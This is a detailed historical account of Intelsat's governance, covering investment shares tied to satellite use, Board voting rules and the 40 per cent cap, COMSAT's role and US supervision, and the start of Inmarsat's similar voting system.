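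Opposition to regional systems came largely from poorer countries with long-distance traffic. Malaysia told the 1969 conference that rich nations would take the profitable traffic and leave the poor "to shoulder the burden of the global system". It asked delegates to reject regional systems in any form. American officials made a similar argument, noting that a recent ground station had cost $2.75 million, while a small country's investment in the satellites came to about $50,000. A station could work with only one satellite at a time, so a country whose traffic was split between two systems might need a second station, or at least a second antenna.

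The United States had deliberately left regional satellites out of its 1967 proposals, partly because officials expected that they might later want to trade a concession on the subject for something else. Their fallback was to accept compact regional systems if the governing body had to review each one for radio interference and economic harm to Intelsat before approving it.

The treaty kept the two tests but dropped the power of approval and the geographical limit. A member planning a separate international system had to consult Intelsat about interference and "significant economic harm", and the Assembly of Parties would then issue its findings as recommendations. The United States and Malaysia failed to get most of what they wanted on this clause, while Europe kept the freedom to build rival systems, which became important in the 1980s.

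### Why the United States gave way

The United States had to negotiate because of the promise of 1964. The interim agreement also required the committee to consider whether a permanent organisation with a general conference and an international staff should replace the existing arrangements, as Switzerland's delegate reminded the 1969 conference. But the promise did not specify a voting rule. When American officials debated the veto in 1968, the argument for giving it up was that other countries would refuse to accept it, not that the United States had promised to surrender it.

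The other common explanation is that the Americans expected their technical lead to disappear and settled while they could still get good terms. Contract figures from December 1968 show that the lead was narrowing. Foreign firms had received less than 1 per cent of the contract for the second generation of Intelsat satellites and 6.5 per cent for the third, and were due to receive about 35 per cent for the fourth. But part of the increase was a political choice. European participation added an estimated $4.4 million to the cost of the fourth generation, and the Americans acknowledged bending the rule that contracts should go to the best offer.

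There is little sign that fear of European technology decided the voting question. In the paper on COMSAT's future, officials wrote that Intelsat's need for the company was as obvious to its partners in 1968 as in 1964. They took European ambitions more seriously when discussing regional satellites, because the Europeans could afford a system and wanted one to help their industry. But they still called the danger of many wasteful rival systems "more theoretical than real", and Italy's satellite company doubted that a European system would pay if the global one worked well.

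The officials had more immediate reasons for giving up the veto. They wanted Intelsat to remain the single global system, so they needed to keep the Europeans in and attract more countries. About half of the 135 members of the International Telecommunication Union had still not joined. France was arguing that only a federation of regional systems could include the Soviet Union, which had proposed its own international network, Intersputnik. Keeping the American veto would have strengthened that argument. The officials also expected always to find a few allies in an important dispute, so they thought they would rarely be overruled even without a formal veto.

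## How use of the satellites set votes on the Board of Governors from 1973

From 12 February 1973, Intelsat set each Signatory's investment share according to what it owed for using the satellites, and based its voting weight on the Board of Governors on the part of that share that came from certain services. The American majority had previously rested on percentages that negotiators fixed in 1964. Under the new rules, Intelsat recalculated the shares each year, so a Signatory's voting weight rose or fell with its share of the traffic.

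Article IX of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* covers seats and votes on the Board, and Articles 4 to 8 of the Operating Agreement cover finances.

### From bills to investment shares

Intelsat measured use of the space segment in dollars. It divided the charges a Signatory owed for the previous six months by the number of days for which the Signatory owed anything. The Signatory's investment share was this average daily charge as a percentage of the total for all Signatories.

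Dividing charges by days of use helped newcomers. If an established user owed $1.8 million for 180 days and a country that had just opened its ground station owed $1 million for 100 days, both averaged $10,000 a day and received the same share. But a Signatory with fewer than 90 days of charges was treated as having used nothing, which presumably stopped a short burst of traffic from earning a year's votes. A Signatory could still have doubled its share by concentrating $1.8 million of use in 90 days, for an average of $20,000 a day, but ordinary telephone traffic is too steady for this to have mattered much.

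Use was measured in dollars owed, so prices affected votes. Suppose two Signatories each owed $10 million, the first for telephone circuits alone and the second in equal parts for telephone and television. If the Board doubled the price of television and nobody changed their use, the second Signatory would owe $15 million, and its part of the pair's combined share would rise from 50 to 60 per cent. The Board could therefore in principle have shifted votes through the prices it set. But it had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service and follow any general pricing rules from the Meeting of Signatories, where each member had one vote.

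Intelsat recalculated the shares on 1 March each year, counting only charges for use from September to February. Under its rules, it skipped the recalculation in March 1973 because the treaty had come into force only 17 days earlier. The initial shares therefore lasted until March 1974 unless a Signatory joined, left or began to use its own ground station. When one of these events gave a single Signatory a new share, Intelsat scaled the others up or down in proportion. If a new Signatory entered with 1 per cent, a Signatory with 40 per cent fell to 39.6.

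COMSAT did the first calculation. As Intelsat's manager, it had to send out weekly estimates of each member's share during the 60 days before the treaty took effect, and final figures within three days afterwards. It also had more votes to lose than any other member. That month it told employees in its staff magazine to expect an American share of around 40 per cent (COMSAT, 1973).

The new shares applied to payments from 1 March, but to seats and votes only from the first day of the next annual Meeting of Signatories. In 1995 and 1996 those meetings took place in April, so the delay was about a month.

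### The minimum share

Every Signatory had to hold an investment share of at least 0.05 per cent, even if it did not use the satellites. If Intelsat's assets were worth $300 million, that minimum share was worth $150,000.

These small stakes slightly reduced everyone else's. Fifty members that made no use of the satellites would together hold 2.5 per cent, leaving 97.5 per cent for the rest. A member with 40 per cent of all use would have an investment share of 39 per cent. The minimum therefore shifted a little influence from heavy users to countries with almost no traffic, which had to pay for their shares.

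### What a share cost

When the Board called for capital, each Signatory paid in proportion to its investment share. The treaty limited the total at risk, which was the capital Signatories had paid in and not yet recovered plus the amount Intelsat had still to pay on its contracts. The limit began at $500 million. The Board could raise it by up to a tenth, and any larger increase needed the approval of the Meeting of Signatories. With the total at $500 million, a Signatory with a 40 per cent share had $200 million at stake and one with the minimum share had $250,000.

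Whenever shares changed, Signatories whose shares rose also had to buy the increase from those whose shares fell. Intelsat calculated its value by subtracting accumulated depreciation and debts from the original cost of its assets. With assets that had cost $480 million, depreciation of $160 million and debts of $20 million, the value was $300 million. Intelsat then adjusted this figure if it had paid members more or less than the return they were due on their capital.

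At a value of $300 million, each percentage point of investment share was worth $3 million. A member whose share fell from 40 to 35 per cent received $15 million from the members whose shares had risen. A telephone administration whose share rose from 2 to 3 per cent owed $3 million.

An Intelsat member lost votes automatically as its share of the traffic fell. It got back the depreciated cost of the satellites, with nothing extra for the lost influence. By contrast, a company's controlling shareholder can usually refuse to sell, or ask a high price for giving up control. The Intelsat rule could also burden a fast-growing country, because rising traffic brought higher charges and a demand for capital in the same year.

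Intelsat set its charges to cover running costs, repay the members' investment over time, and pay them a return close to the cost of borrowing in world markets, with an allowance for risk. It distributed the repayments and the return in proportion to investment shares.

Once investment followed use, members were less likely to quarrel over prices, because most had little to gain from pushing them up or down. Suppose Intelsat raised its total charges to Signatories by $20 million while its costs stayed the same. A Signatory with 10 per cent of both the use and the investment would pay $2 million more and get about $2 million back. Under fixed quotas, a member with 10 per cent of the investment but only 5 per cent of the use would have gained $1 million from the same increase, and a member in the reverse position would have lost $1 million.

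A Signatory that failed to pay its capital contribution within three months automatically lost its rights, including its vote, but kept its obligations. After another three months, the Board could recommend that the Meeting of Signatories remove it.

A member that chose to leave lost its vote as soon as it gave notice. It received its percentage of the same valuation, usually in instalments, but normally still had to pay its share of contracts that Intelsat had already authorised. A large member therefore could not usually avoid paying for a satellite programme by resigning after the Board had approved the programme.

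### Refusing a larger share

A Signatory that did not want to pay for a larger share could ask to keep its old one, but it could not use this request to reduce its share. Intelsat granted the request only if other Signatories volunteered to take up the difference.

Suppose one Signatory's share was due to rise from 2 to 3 per cent and another's from 4 to 4.5, and both asked to keep their existing shares. Other Signatories would have to take up the 1.5 points. If two Signatories with shares of 20 and 10 per cent volunteered without limit, they would take 1 point and 0.5 points, in proportion to their existing shares. If the volunteers would accept only 0.9 points in total, Intelsat would divide that relief in proportion to the requests, and the first Signatory would have to rise to 2.4 per cent and the second to 4.2.

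When a Signatory's investment share rose or fell, its votes did too, because the treaty spread each change across all the types of use behind the share. A rich member could therefore buy more votes than its traffic had earned. Few votes were ever available this way, because a member could buy them only when another turned down an increase, and they lasted only until the next annual calculation.

The original rules did not limit how far a Signatory that volunteered to invest more could exceed its share of use. In April 1995 the Meeting of Signatories approved an amendment capping each Signatory's investment share at 150 per cent of its share of use, so a member with 4 per cent of the use could hold at most 6 per cent of the investment. The wording appears in the official gazette of the Republic of Cyprus, in *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας* (1998), the law by which Cyprus ratified the Operating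 Agreement. The Signatories must have thought that some members held too much, or soon might, but the amendment does not identify them.

A year later they approved a further change, which would let the Meeting of Signatories alter the 0.05 per cent minimum on the Board's recommendation without another formal amendment.

### Use that earned no votes

All use of the satellites counted towards investment, but only three kinds counted towards votes:

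- international telephone, television and other communications services open to the public
- the same services within one country, if foreign territory or the high seas separated the places they linked
- the same services within one country across an exceptional natural barrier, where no high-capacity land link existed and the Meeting of Signatories had given its approval in advance.

American calls to Hawaii and Alaska earned votes because the Pacific lies between California and Hawaii, and Canada lies between Alaska and the other states. A country's calls to a remote province behind mountains earned votes only if the other members had first agreed that the mountains were an exceptional barrier. Ordinary domestic service earned no votes, and neither did specialised services such as weather observation, space research and navigation.

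The Agreement gives no reason for the distinction, but its main purpose was to provide international communications. The rule meant that a large country could not gain control over everyone's international service by putting its domestic television network on Intelsat's satellites. That country would have paid for more of the system and received more of the return, but its vote would not have grown.

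The votes on the Board normally added up to less than 100 per cent of the investment, because they excluded shares that came from domestic or specialised use and the shares of Signatories that had no Governor. The treaty applied its percentages to what remained. If 8 percentage points of investment came from use that earned no votes and another 4 belonged to unrepresented Signatories, the Board's total would be 88. A member that owned 36 per cent of Intelsat, all of it from international calls, would then have 40.9 per cent of the votes, which is above the 40 per cent ceiling.

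The one exception was for Signatories with the minimum stake of 0.05 per cent. If one of them joined others to share a seat, its whole stake counted towards votes, even if it used the satellites only for domestic service or not at all.

### How members won seats

From 1973 the threshold for a seat, previously fixed at 1.5 per cent, depended on how Signatories ranked by investment share. For the first few months, it was the share of the thirteenth-largest Signatory. After that the Meeting of Signatories reset it each year, aiming for about twenty Governors.

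If the Board had 20 to 22 Governors, not counting those from regional groups, the Meeting kept the threshold at the same place in the ranking. If there were more, it moved the threshold up so that fewer members qualified, and if there were fewer, it moved the threshold down. A telephone administration could therefore lose its seat without losing any traffic, because others had overtaken it.

Each Signatory above the threshold had its own Governor. Two or more smaller Signatories, from the same region or different ones, could pool their shares to reach the threshold and appoint a Governor together. Because of this pooling, a threshold set at the thirteenth-largest share could still produce a board of about twenty.

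Members too small even for that could use the regional seats, which were open to any group of at least five Signatories, regardless of investment. Intelsat used the regions defined by the International Telecommunication Union in 1965, and allowed at most two groups per region and five in all. If too many groups applied, the Meeting first chose the one with the largest combined share in each region, then filled any remaining places with the next largest groups.

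If all five regional seats were filled, the Board would have about 25 to 27 Governors, and at least 25 of the smallest Signatories would be represented on it. At the interim committee's meeting in December 1972, COMSAT counted seventeen members present, who represented 45 of the 83 signatories.

Governors kept their seats until the next annual decision, even if their shares changed. Only a group could lose its seat earlier, if a member left and the rest no longer qualified.

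### The 40 per cent cap on a board of 24

When a Governor's vote exceeded the 40 per cent cap, the excess went to the other Governors in equal parts, however much each had invested.

On a hypothetical board of 24 Governors, the largest member holds 52 per cent, close to the American quota in the late 1960s. Twenty Governors hold ordinary seats, and the other four each represent a regional group of five Signatories with the minimum share. For simplicity, the example assumes that every Signatory is represented by a Governor and that all use of the satellites earns votes. The largest member is 12 points over the 40 per cent limit, so each of the other 23 Governors receives 12 ÷ 23, or about 0.52 points.

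| Governor | Number | Investment share of each, per cent | Vote of each after the cap, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest member | 1 | 52 | 40 |
| Second largest | 1 | 9 | 9.52 |
| Third largest | 1 | 6 | 6.52 |
| Fourth largest | 1 | 5 | 5.52 |
| Fifth and sixth largest | 2 | 3 | 3.52 |
| Middle-sized members | 14 | 1.5 | 2.02 |
| Regional groups | 4 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| All Governors together | 24 | 100 | 100 |

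Equal division strongly favoured those with small shares. The second-largest member's vote grew by about 6 per cent, while a regional group's more than tripled. If the 12 points had gone to the others in proportion to their investment, the second-largest member would have had 11.25 per cent of the vote and each regional group 0.31 per cent.

The cap limited the largest member's votes but not its investment. The member still had to supply $26 million of every $50 million that Intelsat raised, and it still received 52 per cent of the return, but the votes for 12 points of its investment went to other members.

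### Passing and blocking a proposal

The Board had to seek unanimity first. If it could not reach it, a substantive proposal could pass with the support of either at least four Governors holding two thirds of the total vote, or all but three of the Governors, regardless of their share of the vote. Both thresholds were based on the whole Board, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against.

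On the board of 24, a proposal therefore needs either 66.67 per cent of the vote or 21 Governors.

| Governors in favour | Number | Weight, per cent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five largest members | 5 | 65.1 | Fails |
| The six largest members | 6 | 68.6 | Passes by weight |
| Everyone except the largest member | 23 | 60.0 | Passes by head count |
| Everyone except the largest member and two regional groups | 21 | 58.5 | Passes by head count |
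| Everyone except the largest member and three regional groups | 20 | 57.7 | Fails |
| Everyone except the second to sixth largest and two middle-sized members | 17 | 67.3 | Passes by weight |
| Everyone except the second to sixth largest and three middle-sized members | 16 | 65.3 | Fails |

The largest member can block a proposal only if at least three others join it or stay away. Any three are enough, including three regional groups whose fifteen Signatories have together invested just 0.75 per cent of the capital. Without the largest member, opponents need more than a third of the vote to block a proposal, which takes at least eight Governors.

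The cap does not affect this blocking power. With either 52 or 40 per cent, the largest member has more than a third of the vote, so the others can never pass a proposal by weight without it. The cap does make it harder for the largest member to pass its own proposals. With its full 52 per cent, it would reach two thirds with just the second- and third-largest members, though it would need one more Governor because at least four must agree. With 40 per cent, it needs five partners.

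A member with more than a third of the vote could therefore block a decision with any three allies, however small. A member with a third or less needed at least three allies with enough votes to bring the total above a third. With 25 per cent, for example, it needed allies holding more than 8.3 per cent between them.

A boycott worked in much the same way. The Board could meet if the Governors present were a majority and held two thirds of the total vote, or if all but three Governors were present. If only the largest member walked out of a board of 24, the other 23 could continue meeting. If three other Governors left with it, the meeting had to stop.

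On procedural questions, however, each Governor had one vote and a simple majority of those present and voting was enough, so the largest member's vote counted no more than a regional group's. The Chairman decided whether a question was procedural, and the Governors could overturn that ruling by a two-thirds majority of those voting, again with one vote each.

This left a gap in the large members' protection. With a sympathetic Chairman, thirteen small Governors with about 21 per cent of the voting weight could in principle have called an important question procedural and then won the vote. The eleven others would have been too few to overturn the ruling. The losers could have gone to arbitration, where a tribunal could annul a decision that broke the treaty. Arbitration would have been slow, but the possibility of it probably made the tactic unattractive.

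### Changing the formula

The formula was split between two agreements, each with its own amendment procedure. The link between investment and use, the 40 per cent cap, the rules on seats and the two ways of passing a proposal were in the Agreement, so only governments could change them. The six-month measure, the 1 March date and the minimum share were in the Operating Agreement, which the Signatories could amend.

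A change to the Agreement first needed the support of two thirds of the governments voting in the Assembly of Parties, where each had one vote. It took effect once two thirds of all the Parties had formally approved it at home, provided that they and their Signatories held two thirds of the investment shares. Approval by 85 per cent of the Parties was also enough, regardless of their investment. For the Operating Agreement, the Meeting of Signatories replaced the Assembly, and the same fractions applied to Signatories.

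The cap did not apply to the two-thirds test for amendments, which used investment shares, so a member with 52 per cent of the investment counted for all 52. Any member with more than a third could block an amendment by that method. The others would then need the approval of 85 per cent of members by head count, or 68 of 80. To stop them, the large member would need twelve others to withhold approval, compared with three on the Board. The twelve would not have to oppose the amendment openly, because failing to ratify it had the same effect.

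A successful amendment bound every member that stayed in Intelsat, including those that had voted against it. The largest investor could therefore lose part of its vote without its consent, though only if nearly every other member agreed. If it rejected the result, it could leave and take the book value of its share.

An amendment to either document lapsed if it had not come into force within eighteen months of its first approval. National procedures often took longer, and in 1995 the Assembly of Parties voted in Copenhagen to remove the time limit from the Agreement. The text in the Cypriot gazette keeps only the minimum wait of eight months.

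Colombia's experience shows how unrealistic eighteen months could be. According to Colombia's *Decreto 1472 de 2002*, the Colombian Congress approved the 1995 amendments in December 1999, and the Constitutional Court upheld them in August 2000. The government deposited its ratification in Washington on 5 November 2001, the year Intelsat became a private company.

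## Companies and telephone administrations as voting members

The organizations that paid for Intelsat's satellites held the votes on its Board. In most countries, this was a government-owned telephone administration. In the United States, it was COMSAT, a private company with shareholders. COMSAT was also Intelsat's largest owner and, until 1979, its paid manager.

### Governments and investors

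Governments joined Intelsat through the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, and investors, called Signatories, joined through the Operating Agreement. The first agreement left relations between a state and its Signatory to that state's own law. Intelsat therefore could not control whether a government told its Signatory how to vote.

If a Signatory withdrew or the others expelled it, its government had to take its place, name a replacement or leave Intelsat. A government could also change its Signatory at any time, as long as the new one took over the old one's obligations. The United States could in principle have replaced COMSAT, but it would have needed another body willing to take on COMSAT's share of Intelsat, around 40 per cent.

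The Signatories carried the financial risk. If Intelsat lost a legal claim that its insurance did not cover, the Operating Agreement required them to pay in proportion to their investment shares, even if the payments exceeded the normal limit on capital. They also gave up the right to sue Intelsat, or each other, over lost or faulty service.

Legal disputes followed the same division. A state could take another state to arbitration, and a Signatory could take another Signatory, but a case between a state and a Signatory needed the consent of both. France, for example, could not force COMSAT into arbitration, but it could bring a case against the United States, and its Signatory could bring one against COMSAT.

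### What each body decided

| Body | Members and votes | Meetings | Main decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly of Parties | Governments, one vote each | Every two years | Amendments to the Agreement, expulsion of a state, relations with non-members, use of the satellites for specialised services |
| Meeting of Signatories | Investors, one vote each | Every year | Amendments to the Operating Agreement, the limit on capital, general rules on charges and ground stations, seats on the Board, expulsion of a Signatory |
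| Board of Governors | Governors, with votes weighted by investment | At least four times a year | Satellites, contracts, budgets, charges, loans, appointment of the chief executive |

In both the Assembly and the Meeting, a substantive decision needed the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting. In the Meeting, COMSAT's vote counted the same as that of an investor with a 0.05 per cent investment share.

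Equal votes gave small members only limited power. Under the Agreement, the Meeting could raise the limit on capital or set general rules on charges only if the Board recommended it. The Assembly could reject the Board's choice of chief executive but could not propose its own, and the Board could dismiss the chief executive for cause without another body's approval. No body could overrule or delay another in its own field, but the Board had to consider the other bodies' recommendations and report what it had done about them and why.

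Small members had more leverage over projects that needed the Assembly's permission. Intelsat could not start buying equipment for a specialised service, such as weather observation, until the Assembly authorised it. Just over a third of the governments voting could therefore stop such a project, however little their Signatories had invested. But most of Intelsat's business was ordinary telephone and television service, which needed no such permission.

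### A company among state administrations

The U.S. Congress decided in 1962 that the United States would take part through a private corporation, to allow the "widest possible participation by private enterprise". Most foreign operators, by contrast, were national and government-owned, according to the General Accounting Office review *Greater Coordination and a More Effective Policy Needed for International Telecommunications Facilities* (Staats, 1978).

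A European telephone administration sold international calls to the public and owned parts of both the undersea cables and the satellites that carried them. When it voted on a new satellite, it had to consider that the satellite might take traffic from its own cables. COMSAT's stake was in satellites, and American regulators let it earn a return on that investment, so it had less reason to ask whether a cable would carry the traffic better.

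In other ways COMSAT was worse off than its partners. The Agreement provided for foreign Signatories to be exempt from American tax on their Intelsat income, but not COMSAT, because it was the host country's Signatory. In 1969 COMSAT also warned American officials that it might lose tax credits and deductions if Intelsat became a separate legal entity with limited liability. It estimated that this could cost it around $5 million a year. Foreign governments did not face this risk because American law already exempted them from federal income tax. The American government's lawyers thought careful drafting could solve the problem, and Intelsat became a legal entity in 1973.

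COMSAT also could not invest in a new satellite until the FCC found that the public interest required one. A ministry that ran its country's telephones could presumably decide this internally.

### How Washington instructed COMSAT

The 1962 Act divided supervision of COMSAT between the President and the FCC. The President had to make sure that the company's dealings abroad were consistent with foreign policy, and the FCC had to decide which satellites the public interest required. The President delegated his role to the State Department and a telecommunications office, later called the Office of Telecommunications Policy.

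In August 1966 the three agencies agreed on a procedure, which Staats reprints. COMSAT had to send them the agenda of each meeting of Intelsat's governing committee at least four weeks in advance. Each agency then chose the items it wanted to give instructions on, and COMSAT could not act on those items until the instructions arrived. The State Department collected the agencies' views and issued the instructions, usually in private. Well before an important question reached the agenda, COMSAT was supposed to tell the agencies what it wanted to do.

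The procedure did not settle which agency had final authority. The FCC held that no other part of government could review its decisions on satellites. It said that if a case reached a public hearing, foreign policy would come second to the public interest as the statute defined it. The State Department replied that the public interest might itself come second to the national interest. A former FCC official told the auditors that the agencies had deliberately left the point vague. When COMSAT was unsure how to act at a Board meeting, it looked to the State Department.

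By the late 1970s, officials from the three agencies were meeting COMSAT before and after each Board meeting. They kept no minutes, so a foreign government or an American competitor would have had difficulty finding out whether COMSAT had voted on orders or on its own judgment.

### The Intelsat V decision

The weakness of this arrangement became clear when Intelsat ordered its fifth generation of satellites. The FCC had worried since 1974 that Intelsat was planning new satellites before it had a firm plan for using the existing ones. That September, COMSAT was instructed to press the Board for such a plan, and from December it had to send the FCC monthly progress reports.

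In February 1976 COMSAT applied to the FCC for permission to take part in building seven Intelsat V satellites. In May it had to tell Intelsat's Board that the American government was "seriously concerned", and in July it had to say that it might not be able to support the programme without a plan for using the satellites.

The Board was due to decide in September, and the FCC had still not ruled on COMSAT's application. On 7 September the State Department, with the FCC's approval, told COMSAT that the government had "no objection" to a vote in favour. COMSAT was to read out a statement that American regulators had not yet authorised it to invest, and have the statement attached to the record. COMSAT objected the next day that sending the statement to every member would cause confusion about the American commitment to Intelsat. (The auditors' report dates the objection to 1977, which must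 be a slip for 1976.) The agencies dropped the requirement to attach the statement to the record, but COMSAT still had to read it aloud.

The Board approved the satellites that month. Staats concluded that the FCC might have lost its chance to refuse COMSAT's application, and might have denied other parties their right to be heard first. The FCC had also ignored its own 1974 policy, which was meant to leave time for public comment before the Board voted. COMSAT officials agreed with officials at the State Department and the telecommunications office that such an instruction limited the FCC's freedom to decide.

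A refusal would have created the problem the State Department had foreseen in 1968. The United States had given up its veto, so the Board could have approved the satellites over COMSAT's opposition. COMSAT would then have owed its share of the cost under the Operating Agreement, while American law forbade it to invest.

Staats recommended that Congress give the FCC the final say on regulatory matters and the President the final say on foreign policy. The President could also override the FCC where there was a clear national interest. COMSAT would receive no final instruction to help build a satellite until the FCC had licensed it. Congress ranked the two authorities in at least part of its satellite law, since a heading in the U.S. Code (2004) refers to "conflicting and prevailing instructions of President".

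### Conflicts of interest

Other members complained that COMSAT advised Intelsat on what to buy while casting the largest vote on whether to buy it. As manager, COMSAT forecast demand, recommended new satellites, drafted the specifications and evaluated the bids. It was also an owner that earned a return on the money Intelsat spent, and it came from the country whose manufacturers won most of the contracts.

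In October 1967 the American government defended keeping COMSAT, telling Intelsat's committee that this would provide continuity and make use of the company's experience. In a booklet for its fifteenth anniversary, COMSAT (1978) judged that it had met its responsibilities "far beyond the expectations" of many people in 1962. But its record did not resolve the complaint of partners who objected to its double role rather than its performance.

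The terms of the management contract were a better answer. The Agreement required Intelsat to repay COMSAT's documented costs and pay it a fixed yearly fee, which the Board negotiated. COMSAT could not increase its fee by spending more, but it also had little reason to limit its spending. Any Governor could demand the information needed to carry out a Governor's duties. The Board could also appoint engineers nominated by other Signatories to help assess designs and specifications, but only with COMSAT's agreement.

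In the United States, COMSAT's rivals were the telephone and telegraph companies that owned the cables. In 1977 these companies and the European administrations wanted a new transatlantic cable, while COMSAT proposed doing without one until at least 1985. The FCC compared the present value of each plan's cost to the American carriers over nine years.

| Plan | New cable by 1985 | Cost to American carriers |
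| --- | --- | --- |
| COMSAT | No | About $170 million |
| FCC's choice | No, but more circuits on existing cables | About $171 million |
| American carriers | Yes | About $202 million |
| European administrations | Yes | About $210 million |

The FCC's figures supported COMSAT, but the carriers disputed them. They pointed to a contradiction in Intelsat's documents about whether Intelsat V could carry the expected transatlantic traffic. The Office of Telecommunications Policy hired two contractors. Both found flaws in the FCC's analysis, and one found the same contradiction in Intelsat's documents. Eight European governments told the State Department that the cable was justified.

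COMSAT and the carriers both made proposals that favoured their own businesses, so neither was a neutral judge of whether the cable was necessary. The FCC calculated that a cable laid in 1981 would require the carriers to collect another $192 million from customers by 1985, including a 10 per cent return on the investment. COMSAT's dual role gave it an advantage over the carriers, because it helped Intelsat prepare the satellite plans that the FCC had to compare with theirs.

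Congress later changed COMSAT's special legal position by providing in *47 USC 765a* that its status as a Signatory gave it no privileges or immunities under American law. A U.S. Senate report on a bill to privatise Intelsat called the old statutory rules on COMSAT's ownership and governance "unnecessarily intrusive".

### From COMSAT to a Director General

The Agreement removed COMSAT as manager in stages. At first COMSAT continued on its old terms while the Board arranged the new contract and appointed the Secretary General, who became Intelsat's legal representative.

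Intelsat dealt with some of the conflicts of interest by separating administrative from technical work. The Secretary General now calculated the investment shares that determined votes, kept the accounts, drew up budgets and recommended charges. If a member planned a rival satellite system, the Secretary General estimated the economic damage to Intelsat, while COMSAT reported on the technical effects.

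But COMSAT answered directly to the Board, not to the Secretary General. The Agreement explicitly ruled out any "supervisory role" for the Secretary General, who could watch COMSAT's major contract negotiations but not take part in them. For almost four years, Intelsat's international staff could therefore report on COMSAT's work but not direct it.

The Agreement set a timetable for the rest of the transfer:

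| Latest date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| February 1974 | The Board begins a study of permanent management |
| 31 December 1976 | A Director General replaces the Secretary General and begins to supervise COMSAT |
| February 1977 | The Board sends its recommendations to the Assembly of Parties |
| February 1978 | The Assembly decides how to organise the permanent staff |
| 11 February 1979 | COMSAT's management contract ends |

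The study had to include reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world. Under the timetable, COMSAT also kept doing the technical work for more than two years after the Director General took charge. This overlap reduced the risk of a sudden break in service and gave the new staff time to learn from the company they were replacing.

After 1979, COMSAT no longer had a guaranteed position, but the Agreement did not stop it from competing for contracts. The Director General had to contract out technical and operational tasks, as far as practicable, to competent organisations of any nationality.

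### Open tenders

Intelsat had to invite bids from all countries and choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If several bids were equally good, it had to choose among them in a way that encouraged worldwide competition. These requirements replaced the interim rule that linked contracts to quotas.

The old rule had satisfied few members. In the main contract for the fourth generation of satellites, British firms were due to receive 13.4 per cent of the work against a quota of 7.3 per cent, and Canadian firms 2.5 per cent against a quota of 3.3 per cent. Argentina complained that spreading contracts among industrial countries raised costs for everyone else, and asked for technical assistance as compensation. Argentina found no support, but the new rule partly met its objection by separating contracts from ownership.

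The Operating Agreement also limited what the manager could do alone. The Board had to approve any invitation to bid for work worth more than $500,000, and then approve the award. The Board could skip an open tender only for contracts of up to $50,000, emergencies that threatened the satellites' operation, administrative needs best met locally, and equipment with only one or very few suppliers. If there was more than one such supplier, all had to have an equal chance to bid.

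COMSAT still had influence under these rules because it wrote the specifications and recommended a winner, and a specification can favour one manufacturer even when anyone may bid. But the Governors had to approve the largest contracts twice, and any Governor could ask for the details.

### Shared inventions

The rules on inventions were meant to stop the companies that did the early work from keeping its benefits to themselves. A contractor owned what it invented, but Intelsat had the right to see the invention without payment and to share it with Signatories and with firms in any member country. They could use it free in Intelsat's satellites and the ground stations that worked with them. For any other purpose, they had to agree on fair and reasonable terms with the owner. The same principles applied to COMSAT's research as manager.

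If an American company designed a better amplifier under an Intelsat contract, a Japanese manufacturer could use the design without charge in its bid for Intelsat's next satellite. To use the design in a Japanese domestic satellite, the manufacturer would have to pay the American company for a licence.

Under a draft that COMSAT and the FCC prepared in January 1969, Intelsat's governing body would have set the terms for outside uses and could have refused any use incompatible with Intelsat's aims. On a strict reading, that could have included use for a competing European satellite. The final text instead left the terms to the owner and the user, and extended free use to ground stations.

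The Board could make exceptions, for example if a contractor had already promised rights in an invention to someone else. A country also needed factories and trained engineers to use a design, so the rules helped countries such as Britain, France and Japan, which were already building up a space industry, much more than countries that had none.

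## Inmarsat's version of the rule, with the Soviet Union as a member, 1976 to 1999

Inmarsat's founders kept Intelsat's principle of basing votes on investment and investment on use. But they measured use differently, set a lower cap on any one member's votes, and persuaded the Soviet Union, which had stayed out of Intelsat, to join.

### Why ships needed their own organisation

In the early 1970s, ships far from land depended on high-frequency radio, which had gaps in coverage and delivered some messages late or garbled. Experts convened by the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), the United Nations shipping agency, expected the channels to be saturated before the end of the decade, according to *The International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1977). More than 60,000 ships were at sea, carrying over 90 per cent of the world's commodity trade.

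Countries with big fleets and small telephone networks, such as Norway and Greece, had little say in Intelsat because its votes depended mainly on telephone traffic between places on land. The Soviet Union was not a member, although it was sixth on IMCO's list of countries with large ships. A distress system works best if every ship has it, because the nearest vessel is often the one that can help.

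IMCO's experts drafted a treaty between 1972 and 1974, and delegations from more than forty countries then negotiated it in three sessions from April 1975 to September 1976. In 1976, a COMSAT subsidiary began a service called Marisat for the US Navy and merchant ships. According to COMSAT's *Viewpoint*, Inmarsat used Marisat's commercial capacity for the first phase of its own service. It could therefore start in February 1982 without waiting for new satellites.

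### The first investment shares

An annex to the *Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976) lists 40 entries with their shares. The shares add up to 101.45 per cent, so the annex required Inmarsat to scale them to 100 when the treaty took effect. The table shows the ten largest shares as listed, and as scaled if every listed country had joined.

| Member | Share listed in 1976 | Scaled to 100 | Intelsat quota in 1964 |
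| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 17.00 | 16.76 | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 12.00 | 11.83 | 8.4 |
| Soviet Union, with Byelorussia and Ukraine | 11.00 | 10.84 | Not a member |
| Norway | 9.50 | 9.36 | Below 1.5 |
| Japan | 8.45 | 8.33 | 2.0 |
| Italy | 4.37 | 4.31 | 2.2 |
| France | 3.50 | 3.45 | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 3.50 | 3.45 | 6.1 |
| Greece | 3.50 | 3.45 | Not a founder |
| Netherlands | 3.50 | 3.45 | Below 1.5 |

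The United States still had the largest share, but it was nowhere near a majority.

The treaty could take effect only after countries with 95 per cent of these initial shares had joined, and it would lapse if they had not joined within three years. Each of the five largest members had more than 5 per cent, so any one of them could have kept Inmarsat from starting by staying out. The annex let other signatories take larger shares after two years, which would have weakened that threat but not removed it.

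The United States joined on 15 February 1979 and the Soviet Union on 13 March, according to the United Nations treaty record. Canada signed on 17 May, and the treaty took effect 60 days later, on 16 July, seven weeks before it would have lapsed. Canada's share probably completed the required total, since the treaty was to take effect 60 days after countries with 95 per cent of the investment shares had joined.

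These shares were provisional. Inmarsat had to calculate new ones from actual use two to three years after service began in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Ocean areas, and every year after that.

### Half for the ship, half for the land

Like Intelsat, Inmarsat measured use by its charges, but it split the credit for each call equally between the country under whose authority the ship operated and the country where the call began or ended on land.

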